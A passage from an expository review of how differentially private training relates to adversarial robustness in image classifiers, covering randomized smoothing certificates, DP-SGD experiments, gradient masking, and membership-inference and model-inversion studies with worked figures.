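The average of such a score equals the integral of Pr[A_k > t] over t from 0 to 1. Integrating both sides gives the same inequality for the averages:

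E[A_k(x)] ≤ e^κ · E[A_k(x′)] + λ.

This also holds with x and x′ swapped. Suppose the top label has an average score of p on the original image, and the runner-up has q. On any altered image within L, the top label then averages at least (p − λ)/e^κ, and every other label averages at most e^κ · q + λ. So the adversary can't change the prediction if

p > e^(2κ) · q + (1 + e^κ) · λ.

For example, suppose a network gives a stop sign average scores of 0.80 for "stop" and 0.15 for "speed limit", with κ = 0.5 and λ = 0.01. The right side is 2.72 · 0.15 + 2.65 · 0.01, or about 0.43, which is below 0.80, so no change of length up to L can make the network misclassify the sign. If the noise is Gaussian and added directly to the pixels, its standard deviation must be √(2 ln(1.25/λ)) · L/κ, a formula valid for κ up to 1. For L = 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1, that is 0.62 per pixel. The same noise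 also gives a weaker guarantee at larger distances. Here the test still passes at κ = 0.81, which corresponds to a distance of 0.16.

In practice the network has to estimate its average scores from repeated noisy runs. With ten possible labels and 95% confidence, 300 runs determine each average to within about 0.10. The test then fails narrowly, because it must use 0.70 and 0.25, and the right side comes to 0.71, just above the 0.70 on the left. With 1,000 runs the uncertainty falls to 0.055 and the test passes.

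Classifying many noisy copies of an input and combining the answers is now known as randomized smoothing. For Gaussian noise on the pixels, the DP inequality gives a valid certificate but not the largest one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling two distributions apart, a change of length r can lower the top score no further than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the normal distribution function. It can raise the runner-up no further than Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ). The prediction is therefore safe up to

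r = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))/2,

which is about 0.58 for the stop sign, more than three times the distance from the DP argument.

Lecuyer and colleagues measured *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and with a certificate. For Euclidean changes of up to 0.1, it was 60% on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and on CIFAR-10. The noise lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.5 and 9.2 percentage points respectively. These were the first such guarantees for networks of that size, but a distance of 0.1 is very small: spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each by less than half a brightness level out of 255.

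PixelDP does not protect any training record. Lecuyer and colleagues describe it as "completely different and orthogonal" to private training, and *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) makes the same point about the learned parameters. Noise added at prediction time can't remove anything the weights already contain, so a network that had memorised every patient's scan could still be certified as robust. PixelDP's success is therefore not evidence that private training makes a network robust.

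### Both guarantees in one network

One network can nevertheless easily have both guarantees. Anything computed from the output of a DP algorithm, without going back to the data, is equally private. A network trained with DP-SGD can therefore have randomized smoothing applied to its predictions without weakening the privacy guarantee. The resulting robustness certificates are also valid, because they hold for any fixed network, however it was trained.

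Making the certificates useful is difficult. A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly private, and no adversary can change its answer. To reach high certified accuracy, a network must classify noisy images correctly, which it usually has to learn by training on them. Lecuyer and colleagues got almost no certified accuracy when they trained without the noise.

If a hospital training a model with differential privacy adds eight noisy copies of each scan as separate records, one patient can influence the model up to eight times as much. Averaging the gradients of the eight copies before clipping avoids this, because the patient still contributes only one clipped gradient.

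*Augment then Smooth* (2023), by Wu, Ghomi and colleagues, combines private training on noisy images with smoothing afterwards. According to *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, the work found that DP-SGD makes the loss surface less smooth, so specialised smoothing techniques are needed to restore certified robustness. This means that ordinary DP-SGD followed by ordinary smoothing gives valid certificates, but for too few images. This is a practical shortfall of one training method, and better training can reduce it.

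### Early evidence that DP-SGD hurts

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, studied how DP-SGD affects the robustness of networks that are not trained to be robust. They trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST digits, once with ordinary gradient descent and once with DP-SGD. For DP-SGD, they used a noise multiplier of 1.3 and a clipping threshold C of 1, which gave ε below 5 at δ = 10⁻⁶. They then attacked both networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), the step-by-step search that adversarial training also uses.

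| Largest change to any pixel (scale 0 to 1) | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| 0.1 | 80.4% | 60.9% |
| 0.2 | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The private network's lower accuracy before the attack explains only a little of the difference. Of the images each network had classified correctly before the attack, the ordinary network still classified about 81% correctly under an attack of radius 0.1, compared with 63% for the private one. The difference shrinks at larger radii only because both networks misclassify almost every image.

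Private training also reduced the average Euclidean distance from a test image to the nearest decision boundary, estimated with a linear approximation, from 1.97 to 1.65. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 81.3% to 70.1%, so Tursynbek and colleagues considered a comparison of accuracy under attack uninformative. They instead compared distances to the boundary, which were about 11% shorter in the private network.

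In Tursynbek and colleagues' experiments, more noise made the MNIST network easier to attack, and so did tighter clipping at a fixed noise level. With very large clipping thresholds, however, accuracy under a strong one-step attack stopped falling and levelled off, at a higher level for larger thresholds. They took this as a setting in which privacy helps robustness. They asked whether the trade-off was fundamental and thought it "hard to find a solid mathematical answer".

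### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

The apparent improvement at large thresholds was probably an illusion. PGD follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. If most of those gradients are zero and the rest are enormous, the search gets stuck, even though adversarial examples may be very close. This problem, called *gradient masking*, makes a network look robust when it is tested only with gradient-based attacks.

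Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, tested for gradient masking on MNIST with two small network designs. They used PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also relies on gradients but looks for the smallest successful change. They also used the Boundary Attack, which masked gradients can't stop because it needs only the predicted labels. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

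These are the results for their own network design, with all distances Euclidean:

| Training | Change needed by Carlini–Wagner | Boundary Attack success within distance 1 | Within distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.20 | 19.1% | 83.2% |
| Clipping at 1, no noise | 1.41 | 19.5% | 65.2% |
| Clipping at 1, noise multiplier 1.3 | 1.37 | 21.6% | 70.9% |
| Clipping at 10, noise multiplier 1.3 | 0.45 | 86.9% | 99.9% |
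| Clipping at 10, noise multiplier 2 | 0.29 | 98.3% | 100% |
| Clipping at 7, noise multiplier 2, only 20 epochs | 1.82 | 82.7% | 99.8% |

With a threshold of 10 and a noise multiplier of 2, PGD stalled after about ten steps, but the Boundary Attack fooled the network on 98.3% of images within distance 1. The last row shows a network that Boenisch and colleagues set up to mask its gradients. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed a larger change to fool this network than to fool the ordinary one, which would normally indicate more robustness, but the Boundary Attack succeeded more than four times as often within distance 1. In networks of this kind, most gradients were zero and the rest were extremely large.

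Boenisch and colleagues concluded that DP-SGD decreases robustness, but their figures support a narrower conclusion. With clipping at 1 and a noise multiplier of 1.3, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed larger changes to fool the private network in the table than the ordinary one. The Boundary Attack fooled the private network less often within distance 2, though slightly more often within distance 1. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, since the Boundary Attack doesn't use gradients. On the other design, a version of LeNet, the same private settings gave mostly worse results. The Carlini–Wagner distance fell from 1.21 to 1.06, and Boundary Attack success within distance 1 rose from 27.5% to 38.5%.

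DP-SGD scales its noise in proportion to the clipping threshold, so ε depends on the noise multiplier, the batch size and the number of steps, but not on the threshold. The two networks in the table with a noise multiplier of 1.3 and clipping at 1 and at 10 therefore have the same formal privacy guarantee, yet the first needs a change of 1.37 and the second only 0.45. A stricter privacy requirement can't explain why the second network is so much more fragile.

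### Private networks that resist attacks better

*Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Zhang and Bu, 2022) focuses on the fact that the clipping threshold and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can be changed without changing ε. Researchers normally choose both to get the highest accuracy on unaltered images, and Zhang and Bu showed that this can result in very poor robustness.

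The experiment used an earlier design for private classification of CIFAR-10 images. A network called SimCLR first learned from public ImageNet photographs without privacy protection. DP-SGD then trained a classifier on top of it with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵. There was no adversarial training, and the PGD attack could change each colour value by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. Each group in the table uses one training method at different learning rates.

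| Training | Learning rate | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 1/512 | 83.4% | 73.4% |
| Private | 1/64 | 89.5% | 81.0% |
| Private | 1/8 | 92.5% | 72.8% |
| Private | 1/2 | 92.7% | 27.0% |
| Ordinary | 1/16 | 94.3% | 79.6% |
| Ordinary | 1/2 | 94.6% | 55.9% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 94.2% | 41.8% |

Raising the private network's learning rate from 1/8 to 1/2 increases its accuracy on unaltered images by 0.2 points but lowers its accuracy under attack by 46 points. A researcher who tuned both private and non-private networks for accuracy on unaltered images would choose 1/2 for each and conclude that privacy had halved the network's robustness. With tuning for robustness instead, the private network is slightly more accurate under attack (81.0% versus 79.6%), although it is about five points less accurate on unaltered images.

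The private network's lead is larger at twice the attack radius. With ε = 2 it kept 69% accuracy, compared with 54% for the ordinary network. Each network used settings chosen for robustness at the smaller radius. Besides the clipping threshold and learning rate, Zhang and Bu named pretraining and the choice of private optimiser as factors. Pretraining on public data reduced the loss of both accuracy and robustness, and the choice of optimiser changed how sensitive the results were to the clipping threshold.

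All the attacks they report use gradients, so masking is possible here too, but there are good reasons to doubt it. Repeated small steps worked slightly better than one large step, and at 16 brightness levels the attack reduced the private network's accuracy to 1.2%. Masked networks usually show neither result. Masking is also less likely because gradients still pass through the public network, which DP-SGD did not train.

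That design also limits what the result can show about private training. Most of the network learned its features from public photographs, and the private data only determined how to sort those features into ten classes. A hospital with unusual scans may have no comparable public images to train on. However, Zhang and Bu reported a similar pattern for a smaller network trained without public data. None of the ordinary models they trained was both more accurate and more robust than the best private one.

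The private networks were also robust only compared with undefended models. Under changes of up to 16 brightness levels, an adversarially trained network kept 18.1% accuracy, while the private one kept 1.2%. Zhang and Bu called private networks almost as robust as ordinary ones on CelebA, a set of 200,000 face photographs, but neither kind was very robust. Under changes of up to 2 brightness levels, a private network at ε = 2 had 1.3% accuracy and the ordinary one had 1.2%. At 4 levels, both had accuracy at or near zero.

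### Why clipping might help

Zhang and Bu also offered a theoretical explanation, using a very simple problem. Each of the two classes is a round cloud of points in d dimensions, one wider than the other. The classifier adds up a point's coordinates and compares the sum with a threshold, and it learns only the threshold.

Examples from the wider class tend to produce larger gradients, so in ordinary training they have more influence on the threshold and move it to where it minimises ordinary errors, which is not where it minimises errors under attack. Clipping at a low value makes all the gradients the same length, which reduces the wider class's influence and can leave the threshold nearer to the robust position. Zhang and Bu proved that whenever the private threshold is on the robust side of the ordinary one, there is some attack radius at which no linear classifier is more robust than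 the private one.

The theorem's radius depends on where the threshold lands, so robustness isn't guaranteed at a radius chosen in advance. In their explanation, the benefit also comes from clipping rather than privacy. The noise only spreads the threshold around its average position, so clipping gradients without adding noise could give the same benefit with no privacy. Results from Boenisch and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. In their own network design, clipping at 1 without noise raised the Carlini–Wagner distance from 1.20 to 1.41, and adding increasing amounts of noise lowered it to 1.37, 1.31 and 1.24.

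This explanation helps reconcile the conflicting experiments. DP-SGD clips gradients, which can help or hurt robustness depending on the data and the network, and adds noise, which mostly hurts it. Ghazi and colleagues also tested only particular training settings when they compared DP-SGD networks with private linear classifiers. None of these studies varied the privacy requirement while letting the algorithm meet it in the best way possible, which a theorem about privacy would have to cover.

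### Adding adversarial training

The normal way to seek both properties is to combine adversarial training with DP-SGD, which can be done without any loss of privacy. At each step, the algorithm searches for the worst alteration of each training image, computes the gradient on the altered image, clips that gradient and adds noise. The altered image depends only on the current weights and that one record, so clipping still limits the record's influence.

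Hayes and colleagues, whose convergence bounds for linear classifiers came up earlier, tried this in 2022 with a three-layer convolutional network on MNIST. Adversarial training used changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and the private networks had ε = 3.8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Accuracy on unaltered test images was:

| | Without DP | With DP |
|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial training | 99.03% | 96.10% |
| With adversarial training | 99.20% | 94.43% |

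Adversarial training did not reduce the ordinary network's accuracy, but it reduced the private network's by 1.7 percentage points. The loss from having both privacy and adversarial training was therefore larger than the two separate losses added together, as it would be if combining privacy with robustness reduced accuracy further. The effect is small, though, and was measured on unaltered images from one easy dataset.

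Under attack, the private networks' accuracy followed nearly the same curve as the ordinary networks', shifted downwards. Adversarial training improved the private networks' robustness slightly less than the ordinary networks'. The difference was larger on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8, which Hayes and colleagues attributed to the larger number of input dimensions. Their bounds don't establish that cause, because they are only upper limits on the training loss, and Hayes and colleagues stress that they don't claim these limits are tight. In the bounds, privacy and adversarial training contribute almost separately, and the only term that combines them is negative.

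They also examined whether the shape of the loss could explain the difficulty. For logistic regression on separable data, the curvature of the adversarial loss at the best classifier is proportional to c/‖θ‖, where c is the size of the perturbations in training and θ is the vector of weights. Clipping keeps the weights small, so it increases the curvature. In 2,500 logistic regressions on MNIST, models with higher curvature tended to do worse on new data. But the privacy noise makes the weights larger on average, which reduces the curvature, so this argument explains how clipping could make robust learning harder but not why noise would.

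### A theorem about two-layer networks

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) gives the most detailed theory discussed here of DP-SGD and adversarial examples in neural networks. It studies a network that is small enough to analyse but uses ReLU activations, as real networks do. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged.

Each input consists of two patches of d numbers. One contains a fixed vector u, the *feature*, which depends on the class and comes in a common and a rare version. The other contains only random noise. For example, a photograph might show a cat in one half and an irrelevant background in the other. The network has m filters for each of two classes. It applies every filter to both patches, sets negative responses to zero and averages the results to get a score for each class.

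DP-SGD adds noise with standard deviation σ to the weights' gradients at each step. Xu and Chen's central quantity is the *feature-to-noise ratio*, ‖u‖/σ, where ‖u‖ is the length of a feature. If σ is 0.5, a feature of length 4 has a ratio of 8, and a rare feature of length 0.5 has a ratio of 1. Their upper bound on the ordinary test loss includes a privacy term proportional to m divided by this ratio, so privacy can raise the loss most for classes with weak features. The term is also larger for rare groups and for groups whose gradients are clipped more heavily.

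Theorem 3.7 concerns the adversarial test loss, the average loss after the worst change within the robustness radius γ. It states that, with high probability, this loss is at most the bound on the ordinary loss plus a term of order

[ TC/m + √(Td) · σ/m + √d · σ₀ ] · γ · d^(1−1/p),

where T is the number of training steps, C is the clipping threshold, σ₀ is the standard deviation of the initial weights, and p specifies how the adversary's change is measured (p = 2 is Euclidean distance).

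The proof tracks the length of the filters during training. Perturbing a patch changes a filter's response by at most the filter's length times the perturbation's length. Clipped gradients can lengthen the filters by an amount proportional to C at every step, which gives the TC part. The noise points in a new random direction at each step, so its contribution grows only with √T. But to keep ε fixed over a longer run, σ has to grow in proportion to √T, which makes the noise part grow in proportion to T.

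Xu and Chen infer that the noise can make networks easier to attack. This may well be true, but the theorem doesn't prove it, because it gives only an upper bound on the adversarial loss, and that bound can rise while the loss stays the same. To show that noise necessarily does harm, they would need a *lower* bound on the loss that grows with σ.

This upper bound is also higher than necessary. For Euclidean distance, the factor d^(1−1/p) equals √d, but it can be dropped from the proof because the perturbation's Euclidean length is already at most γ. With d = 100, as in the paper's simulations, this factor alone makes the extra term ten times too large.

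The length of the filters also doesn't determine how easy the network is to fool. Multiplying every filter by 10 makes both class scores ten times larger on every input. The network still labels every image, altered or not, as it did before, so its robust risk is unchanged, but the bound's estimate of the damage from an attack becomes ten times larger. Long filters can raise the adversarial loss without causing more mistakes, because the network makes its existing mistakes with more confidence.

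The paper contains one lower bound, on the expected *ordinary* test loss, and this bound grows as the feature-to-noise ratio falls. It also applies to the adversarial loss, which is never smaller than the ordinary loss. But the bound reflects only the accuracy that the network loses without an adversary. It doesn't show that privacy widens the gap between performance on unaltered and altered inputs, which would indicate a conflict with robustness. The analysis also assumes that the loss on each example never falls below some positive constant, and it covers only DP-SGD on this kind of data.

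### What the two-layer experiments varied

Xu and Chen tested the theory on simulated data with 450 training examples, features of length 0.5 to 4, and an attack radius of 0.02. As they increased the privacy noise, the adversarial loss rose for some combinations of class and feature. This is direct evidence that DP-SGD can reduce robustness for some groups, but the simulation was small and matched the theory's assumptions.

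Their experiments on real images instead varied how much background was added around each image. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ε fixed at 3, and shrank each padded image back to its original size. More padding made the pictured object smaller, which was meant to imitate a weaker feature. The attack could change each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels.

| Padding | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, under attack | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, under attack |
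|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 95% | 58% | 3% |
| 26% | 97% | 89% | 54% | 2% |
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 51% | 1% |
| 62% | 94% | 20% | 48% | 0% |
| 75% | 86% | 1% | 46% | 0% |

The fall from 95% to 1% on MNIST supports the claim that the size of the feature matters for privately trained networks. But the table isn't enough to tell how much of the fragility comes from privacy, because every network in it has the same privacy guarantee and there is no ordinary network for comparison. Padding might make an ordinary network just as fragile, since a smaller digit leaves fewer pixels to tell a 3 from an 8.

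Xu and Chen mention a 2026 analysis by Shi and colleagues that reaches the opposite conclusion about ordinary accuracy. In that analysis, DP noise improves how well two-layer networks generalise when the data have many dimensions. Xu and Chen suggest that their own results describe more moderate dimensions. If both analyses are right, whether noise raises or lowers accuracy depends on the data.

### Which results reach beyond DP-SGD

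Every harmful effect described above comes from clipping gradients or adding noise to them, and DP requires neither. The exponential mechanism is far too slow to use on networks, but it has no gradients to clip and would not produce the long filters in Xu and Chen's proof. Results about DP-SGD therefore can't establish a limit for private learning in general, no matter how many datasets and networks they hold for.

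The favourable results are easier to generalise. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that private training *always* makes networks less robust than ordinary training, and Zhang and Bu's CIFAR-10 networks appear to be one, at least with public pretraining and no adversarial training on either side. Randomized smoothing applies even more widely because it needs only the finished network. It can add certificates to the output of any private algorithm, existing or future, though how many correct predictions those certificates cover depends on the algorithm.

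The lower bound for halfspaces under pure DP covers neural networks, but DP-SGD satisfies only approximate DP, where the question is still open for improper learners. So nobody has proved that a network trained with DP-SGD needs more examples to be both private and robust than to be private alone, even on linearly separable data.

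## Whether robust training exposes training data

Adversarial training without DP has no formal privacy guarantee, so researchers have mostly measured its leakage by attacking the trained models. In most early experiments, robust training made it easier to tell which records were in the training set, though some robust networks leaked less than ordinary ones. Work from 2026 instead links robustness to model inversion, which DP is not designed to prevent.

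### Membership inference against robust models

In 2019, Song and colleagues tested six robust training methods: three forms of adversarial training and three verifiable defences. Their simplest membership inference attack labels an image as training data if the network's confidence in the correct label is above a threshold, because confidence tends to be higher on images the network was trained on.

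A second attack, designed specifically for robust networks, alters the image adversarially before checking the confidence. Robust networks often withstand such changes much better on training images than on new ones, so the alteration widens the difference in confidence between the two. A third attack, for the verifiable defences, uses the worst-case confidence that the defence computes.

Random guessing is right 50% of the time. The best of these attacks achieved the following accuracy:

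| Training method | Yale Face | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| Standard adversarial training (PGD) | 68.8% | 64.5% | 75.7% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 64.1% | 59.5% | 67.2% |
| Difference-based adversarial training | 65.6% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| Verifiable, duality | 64.5% | 50.6% | not tested |
| Verifiable, abstract interpretation | 67.1% | 50.8% | not tested |
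| Verifiable, interval bounds | 76.1% | 52.7% | not tested |

Overfitting explains much of this. On CIFAR-10, the network with standard adversarial training correctly classified 96.1% of the altered training images but only 46.6% of the altered test images. An attacker who guesses "training set" whenever the network classifies an altered image correctly therefore succeeds with probability 1/2 + (0.961 − 0.466)/2, or about 74.7%. The best attack's success rate was only one percentage point higher. On Fashion-MNIST, the same calculation gives 64.4%, almost exactly the measured rate. On Yale Face it gives 60.7%, well below the measured rate, so there an attacker learns much more from the confidence scores than from whether the network's answers are correct.

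Leakage also rose with the amount of robust training. When Song and colleagues altered none, half, three quarters or all of the CIFAR-10 training images, the best attack was right 57%, 67%, 72% and 76% of the time, respectively. When they retrained the networks without particular images, the robust network's confidence on those images changed more than the ordinary network's.

The verifiable defences on Fashion-MNIST were an exception and leaked less than ordinary training. These networks classified only 75–90% of their own training images correctly and did nearly as well on new ones. Song and colleagues suspected that the networks were too small to fit the training set robustly. They tested this with the duality method on a fifth of CIFAR-10, which is easier to fit. Attack accuracy rose from 71.5% for ordinary training to 78.5% at a radius of 0.75 brightness levels, then fell at larger radii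 as the network stopped fitting its training data.

A second exception matters more to whether a general law exists. Song and colleagues added a regularisation term to adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's responses to altered and unaltered images. On Fashion-MNIST, this raised accuracy on altered test images from 68.1% to 78.7% and lowered attack accuracy from 64.5% to 51.5%. An ordinary network had 4.1% accuracy on altered images, and attack accuracy against it was 57.1%, so the regularised network was far more robust and also leaked less. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by about five percentage points. On Yale Face, the method helped less, and the robust network still leaked more than the ordinary one.

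So robust training doesn't always increase average vulnerability to these attacks. But an attack that is right 51.5% of the time across a whole dataset could still be right nearly every time about a few unusual people.

### Does robust training leak because it needs more data?

One common explanation is that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning, so a robust network overfits a dataset that would have been large enough for an ordinary one. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues proved the first part of this for a particular kind of data, in which each class is a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. A single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn one that withstands a change of fixed size to every coordinate grows roughly as √d, whatever the algorithm.

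That theorem is about certain distributions. Hanneke and Shaeiri showed that, in the worst case over distributions, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. A shortage of data also doesn't have to cause overfitting. A network can do equally badly on training images and new ones, as the networks trained with verifiable defences on Fashion-MNIST nearly did, which leaves little for a membership inference attack to detect. Overfitting can also expose training data without robust training. The attacker reached 71.5% accuracy against the ordinary network trained on a fifth of CIFAR-10.

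In 2020, Hayes found that adding training data can at first increase the difference in leakage between robust and ordinary training. This suggests that a shortage of data is not the whole explanation, because more data should then shrink the difference steadily. Hayes measured leakage by the loss gap, which is the average loss on new examples minus the average loss on training examples. Under some simplifying assumptions, a larger loss gap makes membership inference easier.

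The model has two Gaussian classes in d dimensions. Each coordinate has mean μ in one class and −μ in the other, with standard deviation σ. The classifier is linear with weights between −W and W, and the adversary can change every coordinate by up to γ. With K = dWσ√(2/(πn)), the loss gaps after n examples are

ordinary gap = K · e^(−nμ²/(2σ²)),

robust gap = K · [e^(−n(γ+μ)²/(2σ²)) + e^(−n(γ−μ)²/(2σ²)) − e^(−nμ²/(2σ²))].

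For μ = 0.1σ and γ = 0.05σ, these formulas give the following gaps, as fractions of dWσ:

| Training examples | Ordinary gap | Robust gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.088 | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.021 | 0.029 | 1.4 |
| 500 | 0.0029 | 0.016 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.00017 | 0.0071 | 42 |

Below about 104 examples, robust training leaks slightly less than ordinary training in this model, and above that it leaks more. Both leakages shrink towards zero as the data grows, but the ordinary classifier's shrinks much faster, so the ratio of robust to ordinary leakage keeps growing.

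The ratios in the last column are somewhat too large. When a coordinate's average in the training data is smaller than γ, the formula gives its weight the wrong sign, but a weight of zero minimises the adversarial loss. Correcting this changes the four ratios to 0.97, 1.2, 3.3 and 21 but doesn't move the crossover.

Hayes also proved that at γ = 2μ robust training has the smaller gap for every dataset size. But a change of 2μ in every coordinate moves the centre of one class onto the centre of the other, so no classifier could be both accurate and robust at that radius, and the small-radius case is the relevant one here. Hayes accepted that inputs altered this much should change class, and said the paper was about the effects of the training procedure, not about adversarial examples as such.

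Experiments on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8 brightness levels followed a similar pattern. With 200 to 500 training images, robust networks resisted membership inference better than ordinary ones. With more images, both leaked less, but leakage fell faster for the ordinary networks. Five hundred images is 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, so in practice people are more likely to train on larger sets, where robust networks leak more than ordinary ones.

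### He and colleagues' upper bound

In *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*, He, Fu and colleagues (2020) claim to be the first to establish "the theoretical foundations for the privacy-robustness trade-off". They define the *robustified intensity* of a training step as the length of the longest gradient that any example could produce in adversarial training, divided by the same quantity in ordinary training. They prove that adversarial training satisfies (ε, δ)-DP, with ε and δ that increase with the intensity over the whole run.

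He and colleagues' DP guarantee can't establish a trade-off between privacy and robustness, because it is only an upper limit on leakage. If one algorithm provably has ε ≤ 2 and another ε ≤ 4, the second may still leak less. To show that robust training has to leak more, they would need a lower bound on its privacy loss that rises with robustness.

The guarantee itself also has a problem. Ordinary gradient descent adds no noise on purpose, so He and colleagues rely on the randomness from choosing batches of examples. They model it as Laplace noise because histograms of real gradients had roughly that shape. But DP has to hold for every dataset, including one whose records are all identical. In that case every batch gives the same gradient, so there is no noise, and adding one different record could visibly change the model.

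Even if large gradients do cause leakage, they are a property of the training method. DP-SGD clips gradients, so their original size no longer affects the privacy guarantee, and any penalty is lower accuracy or robustness.

He and colleagues also ran membership inference attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, and reported that leakage rose with the measured intensity. These results support Song and colleagues' finding about standard adversarial training, but the theorem adds little further support.

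### Could robustness require memorisation?

A lower bound might come from theorems about memorisation. In 2020, Feldman proved that accurate learning can require a model to memorise the labels of individual training examples. The argument applies to data with many rare subpopulations, and Sanyal and colleagues showed that private learners do badly on data of this kind. When an example appears only once, a learner has no way to distinguish a fluke from the only sample of a group that will appear again, and it will do worse on such a group if it doesn't fit the label. In 2021, Brown, Bun and colleagues constructed tasks in which every sufficiently accurate model must encode almost everything about many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task.

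These theorems already apply to robust learners, since a classifier with low robust risk also has low ordinary error. But the memorisation then follows from accuracy alone. To show that robustness itself forces memorisation, a theorem would have to use data on which some accurate learner avoids memorising but every robust learner memorises.

Such data is not hard to construct. Suppose there are N equally common groups of patients, and a coin flip determined each group's diagnosis. Every scan contains a large pattern that identifies the group and a faint mark that indicates the diagnosis, with value +0.4γ for ill and −0.4γ for healthy. The patterns for different groups are many times γ apart.

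A classifier that reads the mark is always right and needs no training data, so it is perfectly private. But an adversary can erase the mark with a change of 0.4γ, and the scan then looks the same whatever the diagnosis. A robust classifier has to use each group's diagnosis, which it can learn only from that group's records.

Without privacy, one record per group is enough. After about 2.3N records the learner has seen 90% of the groups, and by guessing the rest it gets a robust risk of about 5%. Now require pure DP, and suppose that a group has c records. Reversing its diagnosis means replacing all c of them, which takes 2c steps between neighbouring datasets. Averaged over the two possible diagnoses, the learner's chance of being robustly right about the group is therefore at most

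e^(2cε) / (1 + e^(2cε)).

At ε = 0.1, the bound is 55% for a group with one record. Because the bound is concave in c, the number of records in a group, spreading the records unevenly can't help. A robust risk of 5% therefore requires an average of at least ln 19/(2ε) records per group, or about 14.7N in total. Robustness alone requires 2.3N, and privacy alone requires none. The result holds for any learner, including neural networks, and a sufficiently small δ barely changes it.

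The gap grows as 1/ε, so it is large only when privacy is strong. At ε = 1, the bound is about 1.5N, which is less than robustness alone requires. If the number of groups grows with the dataset, as in the construction of Sanyal and colleagues, collecting more data does not remove the extra robust risk.

We lack a reason to think that real data look like this. Someone would have to show that real images contain fragile cues that work even for rare cases, while the robust cues for those cases have to be learned one case at a time. There is good evidence for fragile cues in general, since image classifiers often rely on patterns, called *non-robust features*, that predict the label on new images but are too faint for people to see. It is much less clear that learning robust cues requires memorising individual examples. For instance, a stop sign's shape is a robust cue that a network can learn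 from thousands of other stop signs.

### Model inversion and non-robust features

Non-robust features are also central to the 2026 work on model inversion. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp and colleagues studied face recognition networks. The attacker has full access to a network and an image generator trained on other people's faces, and adjusts the generator's input until the network confidently identifies the generated face as the target person. A separate classifier then checks whether the face resembles the target. The reconstruction rate is the share of attempts that pass this check.

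Torp and colleagues collected 18 networks, some undefended and some with one of three defences against model inversion. They fitted a regression to predict each network's reconstruction rate from its ordinary accuracy and its accuracy under adversarial changes of three sizes. The regression had a pseudo-R² of 0.952, where 1 would be a perfect fit, and an average error of about four percentage points. Faces were harder to reconstruct from networks that adversarial changes fooled more easily.

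The regression fits five coefficients to 18 networks, and the 0.952 measures its fit to those same networks, so it may overstate how well the formula would predict new ones. Torp and colleagues also measured robustness at unusually small radii, about 0.6, 0.13 and 0.003 brightness levels, because nearly every network had zero accuracy under attack at the customary radius of 8. An ordinary 8-bit image file can't store such small changes, and a network that withstands them may still fail against any realistic attack.

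The correlation could have another cause, so they ran a randomised experiment. They invented *anti-adversarial training*, which teaches a network to use non-robust features. The method imperceptibly alters a photograph of one person until the network's prediction shifts towards a second person, then trains the network to label the altered photograph with the second person's name. An ordinary loss on unaltered photographs keeps the network accurate.

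Torp and colleagues trained ten networks and randomly chose five for this treatment. The reconstruction rate was 84% for the untreated networks and 6.5% for the treated ones. In their main comparison, a treated network recognised 93.9% of unaltered faces, compared with 95.8% for an undefended one. But changes of 0.003 brightness levels reduced the treated network's accuracy to 11.9% and did not affect the undefended network.

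This is strong evidence that pushing a network towards non-robust features can prevent reconstruction by these attacks. A law would need the converse, that *every* accurate network that resists reconstruction is easy to fool. The experiment can't establish that, however many fragile, private networks it finds, because it didn't look for a network that was both robust and private.

### Testing the relationship on other defences

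Torp and colleagues expected their regression to fail for defences that work by disrupting the attacker's gradients. Smith and colleagues tested whether those defences were real exceptions or whether the attacks had failed. Gradient masking raises the same concern in the experiments on DP-SGD.

Two simple changes to the standard attack, replacing its loss function and multiplying its learning rate by ten, made it more successful in 25 of 26 combinations of training method and dataset on the main network design tested. On one set of celebrity faces, the reconstruction rate rose from 10.5% to 69.2% for a defence called NegLS and from 40.1% to 87.3% for another called Trap-MID. Anti-adversarial training was barely affected, so its protection doesn't seem to depend on the standard attack's settings.

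They also questioned the classifier used to judge the reconstructions, since it may itself rely on non-robust features and miss a likeness that a person would see. They therefore trained a second classifier adversarially. On the same reconstructed faces from one adversarially trained target network, the original classifier recognised 43% and the robust one recognised 90%.

Smith and colleagues then fitted the regression to 16 networks that had either no defence or one of the three original defences, and used it to predict leakage for 32 others. Those 32 covered five newer defences, two strengths of adversarial training, and MixUp, a common technique of training on blended images.

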